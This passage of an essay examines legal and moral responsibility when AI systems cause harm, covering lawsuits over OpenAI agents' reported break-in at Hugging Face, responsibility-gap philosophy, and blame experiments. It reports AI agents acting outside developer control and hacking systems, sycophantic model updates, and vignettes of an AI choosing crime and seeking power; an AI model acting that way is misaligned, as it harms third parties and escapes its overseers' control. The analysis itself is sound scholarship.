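Responsibility depends more on when a test was run than on when its results were announced. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing old records after OpenAI's disclosure, so a court should judge them by what Anthropic knew when it ran those tests. A developer that runs a similar test now has much less of an excuse. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) says that by late September there were reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents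 misbehaving. Because these reports are public, each company's disclosure also puts its rivals on notice.

A developer that can no longer say the danger surprised it may argue that the danger is known but unsolved. The claimant can reply, as in a case about a product on sale, that the company could have waited. OpenAI itself paused some training after the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

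Repeating a test that has already gone wrong could also bring a company closer to recklessness, which depends on awareness of the risk. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they reduce a safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can be an effective defence. But the assessment can also prove that somebody knew about the danger and approved the test.

### The victim won't sue

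Hugging Face has the most direct claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said soon after the attack that it would not take legal action for the time being. He had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). He also called for a new legal framework. His company was already working with OpenAI on the investigation, and may have thought cooperation more useful than years of litigation over an untested claim.

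Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to CNBC, the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by AI systems acting outside the developer's control (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the incident serious but said the suit was "completely without merit".

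LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, and sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws. Private claimants must show that they suffered a loss, and LASST cites the staff and money it had to divert to deal with the incident. OpenAI will probably argue that a campaign group chooses how to spend its money. Courts also don't count what a group spends on the lawsuit itself as a loss.

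The California law, like the federal one, depends on state of mind, so LASST has to show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone else to. Since no one ordered the attack, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness usually means that a person thought something was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out.

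In Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the word "rogue" works against the company, because the suit accuses OpenAI of knowing its agents were out of control and failing to restrain them. According to OpenAI's published account, one team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much those signs mattered. That looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness, although internal messages could show otherwise.

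LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision. The law prevents OpenAI from using "the model went rogue" as a defence. It probably also rules out "the model was misaligned" if that only means the model acted on its own. But the claimant still has to prove everything the computer-crime law requires, including knowledge.

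The group wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. Part of the proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" doing so. If OpenAI didn't knowingly attack Hugging Face, that part might not forbid a similar accident. Another part, which would forbid unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, would be more useful.

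### California's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his complaint, he rejects the "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. He accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares.

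A public nuisance claim avoids some of LASST's difficulty. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. The state didn't have to show that the companies knew which children the paint would poison. Bonta can similarly use OpenAI's publications about misalignment to argue that it knew its models were dangerous, without proving that anyone expected an attack on Hugging Face.

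*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major developer faces. Google used much the same argument about hallucinations. OpenAI's objection may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed break-ins. But it is a poor defence, because *The T.J. Hooper* lets a court find a whole industry careless, and OpenAI had better safeguards available in its own products.

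Bonta is asking for fines of $2,500 per violation, an order to stop the harm, and repayment of OpenAI's gains. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would come to $200,000. If it counted one violation for every Californian whom OpenAI had misled about its testing, the fines could reach billions. The claim about OpenAI's public assurances may therefore cost the company far more than the claim about the break-ins.

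The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A coalition of 15 states had separately demanded an account of the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI can point to its technical report and to the independent investigation that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published the same day. Both cover the Hugging Face attack, but California wants details of every incident the company knows about. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the state's suit or LASST's.

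## Who is morally responsible when nobody could control the model?

A court can make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault. Blame is harder to justify, because most people think it unfair to blame someone for an event she could neither foresee nor prevent. Calling a failure an alignment problem seems to excuse people on those grounds, because if nobody knows how to control a model, perhaps nobody deserves blame for what it does.

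### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if she caused it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it could result from what she did. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) calls the last two requirements the control condition and the epistemic condition.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a learning machine causes harm, nobody might meet both conditions. He starts with older products, whose instructions settle who is responsible. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

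Suppose the lifts in an office tower use a neural network to adapt to traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own parameters since leaving the factory, so it could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

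He was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while people use them. Many chatbots' parameters stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same model its customers will use. But chatbots fit his description of neural networks as black boxes.

The argument is weakest in two footnotes. In one, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it didn't advertise their dangers properly. In the other, he considers a manufacturer that knows how often its lifts go wrong, and dismisses this knowledge as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question" because a statistic can't rule out errors. But people often blame each other based on statistics. A drunk driver doesn't know that he will hit anyone, and on most trips he won't, but he knows enough to deserve blame if he does.

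*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for AI agents, pointing out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But nobody has complete control over a car or a surgical operation either, and drivers and surgeons still sometimes deserve blame.

### Four gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

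- Culpability: nobody deserves blame, because AI has made the harm too hard to predict or control.
- Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions to those affected, like a doctor who can't say why she reached a diagnosis with the help of AI.
- Public accountability: officials can't explain their decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private company built the system they rely on.
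- Active responsibility: people who design or use AI don't notice their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The unsolved alignment problem could widen the gap in culpability, and it makes a model's individual replies hard to explain. But a company can still explain why it released the model, how it tested it and why it left out a filter. The problem should also narrow the gap in active responsibility, because engineers who discuss misalignment every day can hardly miss the danger.

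Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and corporations created gaps in culpability long before machines could learn. They worry about these gaps partly because people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, and partly because victims are less likely to receive compensation.

Other philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. One way to develop this idea is to treat correcting a faulty machine as a way of holding it responsible. Goetze objects to such proposals because retraining a model is more like retraining a badly raised dog than like blaming a person. Retraining the medication chatbot might prevent further injuries, but it wouldn't settle who owes the injured patient an explanation.

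### Blaming the earlier choice

A more convincing reply to Matthias is that people can be to blame for an outcome they couldn't control if they are to blame for an earlier choice that led to it. Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he crashes, but he could have decided not to drive.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car, and she didn't know a seizure was coming. But she knew she might have one, weighed that risk against her wish to drive, and decided to drive. The chapter makes a similar point about an army officer who gives a child a gun. If the child kills civilians, the officer is responsible even though he couldn't control what the child did.

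The medication company is in a similar position to the driver, except that it takes the risk millions of times. Without the filter, each conversation has about a one in a million chance of injuring someone. Over 10 million conversations, the chance that nobody is injured is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000. The company can therefore be practically certain that it will hurt somebody, even though it doesn't know which patient.

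Critics hardly need tracing to blame the company for the seven or eight injuries that the filter would have prevented, because the company could have installed it at any time. For the other two or three, they would have to trace blame to the decision to release the chatbot or keep it running, and tracing can't establish blame if that decision was reasonable, as it may have been. Similarly, few people would blame a driver for a crash caused by a seizure if her doctor had cleared her to drive after years without one, although she knowingly took a small risk.

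The alignment label is therefore a poor moral excuse for a company that was free to delay the chatbot's release. By using the label, the company admits that it knew of the risk, which satisfies the epistemic condition for responsibility. Its lack of control over a particular reply doesn't excuse it either, because tracing bases responsibility on the earlier decision to release the chatbot. As in negligence law, a better defence would be that the chatbot's benefits justified the risk.

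### Unknown risks, many hands and willing users

Tracing fails if nobody could have known about the danger when making the earlier choice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that a responsibility gap may remain in such cases. Suppose a developer tuned its chatbot to sound warmer before researchers discovered that warmth can make models less accurate. The chatbot's benchmark scores might have given the developer no reason to suspect a problem. The developer would have known that models can behave strangely, but that knowledge is too vague to justify blaming it for every strange thing its chatbot does.

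Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy, and Goetze contrasts two views. Michael Zimmerman thinks a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if her ignorance came from an earlier act that she knew was wrong. George Sher thinks she can be to blame even if she was never aware of doing wrong, as long as her ignorance came from her own traits, such as her beliefs and dispositions. On both views, a developer is to blame if it cancels a safety test because it fears the result. If it never thinks of testing because its managers care only about growth, it probably escapes blame on Zimmerman's view but not on Sher's. Sher's view seems better suited to AI companies, since on Zimmerman's, managers could avoid blame by never thinking about safety.

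Blame is also hard to trace when many people share the work. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the ship's design made matters worse. According to the handbook chapter, such cases involve too many responsible people rather than too few, and it is hard to work out how much each contributed.

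That answer may not fit a large AI company, where one team may know about a danger while another decides to release the model without knowing about it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack describes a similar case, in which one team saw warning signs but the leaders didn't grasp their importance. In such cases, there may be no one person who both knew about the danger and made the decision. But the company can still deserve criticism for failing to pass on warnings, and so can the managers whose job was to make sure warnings were passed on.

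*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds the same difficulty with AI agents that trigger one another's behaviour. It asks whether the agent's owner, the user who set it off or the organisation that deployed it should be responsible. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the likely result as "mutual deflection", in which each party points to the system's complexity to reduce its own share of responsibility. An unsolved alignment problem makes this easier, because each party can truthfully cite it. However, the problem applies equally to all of them, so it gives none of them a reason to shift the blame to another.

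Users who knowingly accept a risk also complicate tracing, because they too made an earlier choice. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes AI agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk from agents whose attitudes the developer sets. If an investor tells an agent to gamble with her savings and it loses them in the way she was warned about, she has little reason to blame the developer. She has much more reason to if the developer made the agent reckless by default.

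She also has to understand the risk for her acceptance to count, and she can't accept it for other people. The cyclist hadn't agreed to share the road with a driver who might have a seizure, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to OpenAI's test.

The handbook chapter places much more responsibility on users. It calls the user "the most obvious culprit" when an autonomous car or weapon does harm, because the person in the car knows what kinds of accident can happen. This is surprising, since the designers knew more and had more control. This kind of reasoning also worries the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish.

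### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators of automated systems often absorb blame in the same way. When the whole system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened and then jammed, letting cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Even so, a front-page headline in the Los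 Angeles Times two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors in a storm, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. They made a fatal mistake, but relying on automation had left them badly prepared, with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

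Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), which presents an earlier version of the idea, stresses that operators can be blamed without anyone planning to scapegoat them. If designers automate most of a task and leave a person to handle emergencies, that person will be present at every accident, and her mistakes will be easier to see than the designers'.

### The crash in Tempe

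On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down for much of the trip.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and each time the classification changed, it started predicting her path afresh. Uber's designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a marked crossing. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving tests, to avoid conflicts with Uber's own system, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

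The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. Researchers had known for decades that people who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the driver, but not Uber. In March 2019 a county attorney in Arizona said she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with some of Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash.

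Vasquez was at fault, because she could have kept her eyes on the road, but an operator can be at fault and still be a crumple zone. Uber's managers had more control over the danger than she did, and they had time to think about it. She and Uber were treated differently partly because, under criminal law, it is much easier to prove that one driver looked away than that a corporation was criminally careless. An engineer could also have programmed the software to account for pedestrians in the road, so the crash can be explained without an unsolved scientific problem.

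### Who takes the blame under each description?

Different descriptions of an AI failure put different parties in Vasquez's place:

| Description | Who takes the blame | What that party controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | Her own questions and actions, but not how the model responds |
| Faulty set-up | The deployer | The instructions, the filters and the choice of users, but often not the model |
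| Badly run test | The tester | The test environment, but often not the deadline or the budget |
| Misalignment | The model | Nothing that makes it a fit target for blame |

"Misuse" is a fair description when someone deliberately gets round a chatbot's safeguards to plan a crime. The term is much harder to defend when the user is ill or very young, which is why OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case looks like an attempt to use a boy as a crumple zone. A deployer usually has more control than a user, but a small clinic that rents a model from a large developer can't retrain it. The medication company has no such excuse if it trained its own chatbot. Testers most resemble Vasquez, because they are often junior employees working within limits their managers set.

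Calling a failure an alignment problem makes all of these people seem less at fault, because it places the fault in the model. But the model can't take the blame for them. According to the handbook chapter, punishing or blaming something makes sense only if the response can affect it, and today's machines can't be affected in this way. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) adds that aligning a language model constrains and guides its behaviour but doesn't make it a moral agent. So people who blame only the model aren't blaming anyone who can apologise or change a policy.

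In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline came close to arguing that responsibility for a wrong answer lay with its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said the opposite. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the company to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

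Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

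The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the description of the chatbot as a separate entity is Rivers's reading of the airline's argument. Air Canada didn't claim the error was impossible to prevent or tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. A better-prepared company could have offered evidence of how carefully it had tested the chatbot. But Rivers's main point would still apply, because a business that chooses to answer customers through a machine is still answering them itself.

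### Laundering agency

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham have a name for what Air Canada seemed to be attempting. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), they describe how someone can hide her own responsibility behind a machine or procedure, much as a criminal hides the source of money. On their account, roughly, a company launders its agency if:

1. it is morally responsible for some matter;
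2. it gives a machine or procedure the power to affect that matter;
3. it credits the machine or procedure with qualities that seem to justify this, such as neutrality or reliability; and
4. it thereby obscures its own responsibility for the result.

The medication company meets the first two conditions by letting its chatbot advise patients, and the third if it advertises the chatbot as reliable. Calling the model misaligned is hard to reconcile with the third condition, because it admits that the model is unreliable. But a company could still launder its agency by praising the chatbot before an accident and calling it uncontrollable afterwards. Goetze similarly warns that computing professionals may accept praise for their systems while deflecting demands to repair the harm those systems cause.

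The fourth condition separates an honest use of the label from a dishonest one. Rubel and his colleagues apply their concept to Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that the system let advertisers target people in categories such as "Jew hater", which software had generated from what users wrote in their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive, said that Facebook had "never intended or anticipated" this use, but added "and that is on us". Without that admission, her statement would have been an excuse. OpenAI similarly said that GPT-4o's flattery was unintended but that its own decision to release the update was wrong.

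Agency laundering and a responsibility gap can't both explain the same harm, because laundering hides responsibility that a company has, and in a true gap nobody is responsible. Critics who accuse a company of laundering therefore have to show that it could have acted differently. This is easy for the missing filter and harder for the injuries that the filter wouldn't have prevented.

### Owing something without being to blame

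That leaves harms for which nobody deserves blame, though somebody may still owe the victim something. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener explains this reaction with what he calls strict moral answerability. A person has to answer for a harm, even if he wasn't careless, when he caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The driver owes the family an account of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part in it, and an assurance that he took care. If he did take care, they have no reason to blame him.

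On this view, AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. Engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users may all have to answer for the same accident, and adding more people doesn't reduce what each of them owes. Kiener admits that nobody can hold them all to account in practice, and that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Arizona's treatment of Vasquez shows what that injustice can look like. Kiener suggests that suitable people could volunteer to take responsibility, so that victims have someone to question and nobody is singled out. For a chatbot, the obvious volunteer is the company that sells it.

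Goetze reaches a similar conclusion by comparing developers to parents. If a child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents are expected to apologise and help clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. He argues that computing professionals have the same kind of duty towards people their systems harm.

An alignment failure fits these accounts well. The medication company could tell the two or three patients its filter failed to protect that it didn't know how to prevent their injuries. Calling the failure an alignment problem would then be part of an honest answer instead of a way to avoid giving one. But the patients would still have medical costs, and Kiener separates answerability from liability to pay, so the case for compensation needs a further argument. The simplest is that the company and its other customers benefit from a service that is bound to hurt somebody, so they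 shouldn't leave the whole cost with the few people it hurts.

The United States already does this for certain vaccines. It taxes each dose and uses the money to compensate people with recognised injuries, who don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A similar charge of five cents per conversation would cover the $500,000 a year of harm that the filter wouldn't prevent. Matthias himself notes that society uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

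Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some decisions, such as choosing which patient gets the last ventilator, are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and leaving them to a machine could spare people a heavy burden. This argument is reasonable for hospital staff in an emergency, but it has little relevance to a company that has time to deliberate and chooses, for profit, which risks its customers will run.

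Kiener also doubts that anyone would still need blame once people reliably answered for the harm they caused, except where an investigation revealed a fault. That exception matters for the medication company, which would still be to blame for the seven or eight injured patients it could have protected with a filter, even if it compensated all ten and apologised to each. If people thought the payments settled the matter, the company would have one less reason to install the filter.

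## Do people blame companies less when a model is said to have acted on its own?

Psychologists have studied whom people blame when an AI system causes harm. In most experiments where participants could blame a company, they blamed it more than the AI. Weaker evidence suggests that a change of wording can shift some of that blame, but no published experiment appears to have tested the effect of calling a failure an alignment problem.

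### The AI that robbed a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" without mentioning crime. The AI decides that hacking is the most efficient method and breaks into hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

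The 50 people in Study 1 rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the loss (80 against 42) and was better able to foresee it (68 against 38). But the story didn't mention a developer, so anyone who wanted to blame somebody other than Brown could blame only the AI.

Study 2, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Brown ordered it to hack the bank, participants shifted most of the blame to him. In another version, he told the AI only that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that wealth would increase its own influence. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of misalignment, in which a system pursues power nobody asked it to seek. But participants blamed this AI no more than one that chose a criminal way to carry out a vague request.

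People seem to judge a machine more leniently than a person who makes the same choice. In Study 3, the AI tells Brown to make money and he decides to hack the bank. His blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same decision in Study 2. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found no such general difference, since its participants blamed AI agents about as much as humans or corporations. In one odd exception, they blamed an AI that caused harm less than one that by luck caused none. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people were trying to avoid a responsibility gap.

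### When the story includes a developer

Study 4 is the most relevant to companies because it added the AI's developer. When Brown orders the hack, the developer has already learned from its tests that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but has released it anyway to beat its competitors. When the AI chooses the hack, the developer has tested it too little, and experts say that proper tests could have predicted the failure. In that version Brown also goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. The average blame ratings were:

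| Story | Brown | The AI | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses to hack (Study 1) | 45 | 78 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hack (Study 2) | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses to hack (Study 2) | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack (Study 2) | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hack, developer ignores its test results (Study 4) | 88 | 49 | 78 |
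| AI chooses to hack, developer tests too little (Study 4) | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, significantly higher than the AI's 68, even though the AI had chosen the crime by itself. They also rated the developer at 82 as a cause of the loss, compared with 73 for the AI and 38 for Brown, though the difference between the developer and the AI could be due to chance. People can evidently believe a machine acted on its own and still blame the company that made it.

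Ramakrishnan worries that liability law rewards developers for not looking for dangers, but participants blamed the developer that tested too little about as much as the one that found the danger and ignored it. The comparison is rough because Brown also behaved differently in the two stories.

Carro and Lagnado report that introducing the developer lowered people's ratings of Brown, the user, and left those of the AI largely unchanged. When the AI chose the crime, blame for Brown fell from 50 in Study 2 to 36 in Study 4. But the Study 2 story also described Brown's political ambitions, which Study 4 left out. Compared with Study 1, which also left them out, blame in Study 4 was about nine points lower for Brown and ten points lower for the AI, so it is unclear whether the developer drew blame away from Brown in particular. The developer's score of 82 doesn't depend on this comparison.

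Carro and Lagnado also think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held a human party responsible. But the developer in their story was careless, whereas Matthias's argument was about manufacturers that could not have predicted or prevented the harm. A company that calls a failure an alignment problem suggests that it is in that position. To find out whether people would accept this excuse, researchers would need a story about a developer that had done all reasonable testing.

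The studies also changed the events in the story rather than the label, so no participant had to choose between an "alignment problem" and a "product defect". Study 5 came closest to changing only the description. It presented the AI as a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, blame for Brown was 28, well below his score in either earlier study. A more technical account of the same failure may therefore make the people involved seem less important. The story didn't include a developer, so we can't tell from it whether a company would also be blamed less.

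### The same accident in different words

Grammar alone can affect whom people blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a woman who reaches for a napkin and starts a fire. Some participants read that she "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team repeated the experiment and got the same result.

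Petersen and Almor tested whether this also works for AI, with a story much like the medication chatbot's. A company releases a language model called Dr. A.I., which recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. Half the participants read that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The others read that the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", a system the company had created and designed. Participants then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

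Across both versions, responsibility ratings averaged about 70 for the company, 49 for the AI and a little over 40 for the patients. Petersen and Almor conclude that people held the company less responsible when the wording presented the AI as an agent. They also found that this wording led people with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible.

The finding about the company is fragile. Its average rating was slightly higher when the text presented the AI as an agent, at 72 compared with 69. The opposite effect appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for participants' experience with AI and allowed the effect of the wording to vary with it. Petersen and Almor used such a model because many people chose exactly 50 or 100, and averages can mislead when ratings are that uneven. But an effect large enough to matter in court should be easier to see.

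The sample was 122 students at one American university, after the researchers excluded 35 others who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story. Most said they had little experience with AI. The versions of the story also differed in more than grammar, because the one that presented the AI as a tool mentioned the company more often. *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, a doctoral dissertation (Petersen, 2025), reports that presenting an AI as an agent can make it seem more responsible for good results as well as bad ones. A company that credits its model with a discovery may therefore find it easier to blame the model for an accident.

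### An AI with a dog and a favourite film

A company can also make an AI seem more like a person by giving it a name and a personality. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) examined whether people who see a mind in an AI blame it more, and whether they then blame anyone else less.

In Joo's Study 1, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated the AI's mental abilities, such as planning and feeling emotions, from 1 to 7. People who rated the AI one point higher assigned it about four percentage points more responsibility and the company three fewer. Seeing a mind in the AI may not have caused this difference, because people who already blamed the AI may have been more inclined to see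 a mind in it.

Study 2 therefore gave some of its 163 participants an AI with the persona of a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. These participants blamed the AI more than the others did, but they didn't blame the company any less. This time participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the company less.

For Study 3, Joo went back to asking participants to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility. Of the 101 participants, those who read about an AI called Tony that played the guitar assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company. Both differences were barely significant on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance, and neither would have been significant on the more usual two-sided test. The company still received more blame than the AI.

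Joo's results suggest that giving a model a personality can make people blame it, but it isn't clear that the company benefits. Calling a failure an alignment problem may have less effect than describing the model as having a name and a dog. "The model went rogue" sounds much more like a description of a person than "alignment problem" does.

### When blame has to add up to 100 per cent

American juries often have to divide fault in percentages, so Joo's Studies 1 and 3 resemble a trial more closely than Study 2 does. When the total is fixed, adding another party can reduce the blame assigned to the others.

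Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, showed how this might happen. They asked 113 students to text with a partner and agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script. Some students used an ordinary messaging app, and others used one that suggested AI-written replies.

When the partner refused to agree, students with the ordinary app gave the partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility for the failure. Students with the AI suggestions gave the partner 64 per cent and assigned most of the difference to the AI, even though the partner had never used the suggested replies. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI almost no credit.

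The experiment is only indirectly relevant to companies, because the person who was blamed less was a stubborn stranger. Hohenstein and Jung also had only 24 failed conversations for each app after excluding unusual ones. Only students with the AI app could assign responsibility to an AI on the form, and some may have done so simply because they had the option.

In court, a juror who blames the AI must assign that blame elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors each judge two accidents. In 97 of their judgments, the jurors at first gave the AI some of the fault. When the researchers no longer let them blame the AI, the jurors moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim in 71 of those 97 judgments.

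Part of this is just arithmetic, because removing the AI increases every other party's share if their proportions stay the same. But in about a quarter of the judgments, the user or the victim received more than a proportional increase would give them. With the AI included, one juror gave the victim 10 per cent of the fault, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the same juror raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, but lowered the deployer's to 30.

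A patient injured by the medication chatbot could fare worse, because she is both the user and the victim. If a jury combined those two shares, she would bear 70 per cent of the fault and recover $60,000 of her $200,000 loss. If the company had taken on the AI's share, she would have recovered $110,000. In some states, a victim who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing.

The jurors' explanations suggest why the way an AI system is described might matter. In one story, an AI system deletes a business's data. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company that deployed it. Another also blamed the AI, but added that it could delete the files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to". A company would prefer jurors to think of its model as independent.

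However, jurors who believed that the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories, so jurors may blame an AI without thinking it has a mind. This finding is somewhat at odds with Joo's results, though Joo asked about the particular AI that had caused the harm.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would change their findings of fault when they saw how much the victim would receive. Some learned a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly increase the victim's compensation, and an on-screen calculator showed the amounts as they entered percentages of fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold that triggered the rule, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned such a rule. If a label persuaded jurors to assign a company less fault, they probably wouldn't correct for it when they saw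 how little the victim would receive.

### What people think the company could have done

The alignment label presents the model as independent and also suggests that nobody could have prevented the failure. The suggestion that nobody could have prevented it may affect blame more than grammar or a friendly name do. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, found that when an AI made a wrong high-risk decision, people blamed each party according to whether they thought that party had a duty to prevent such an event and was able to.

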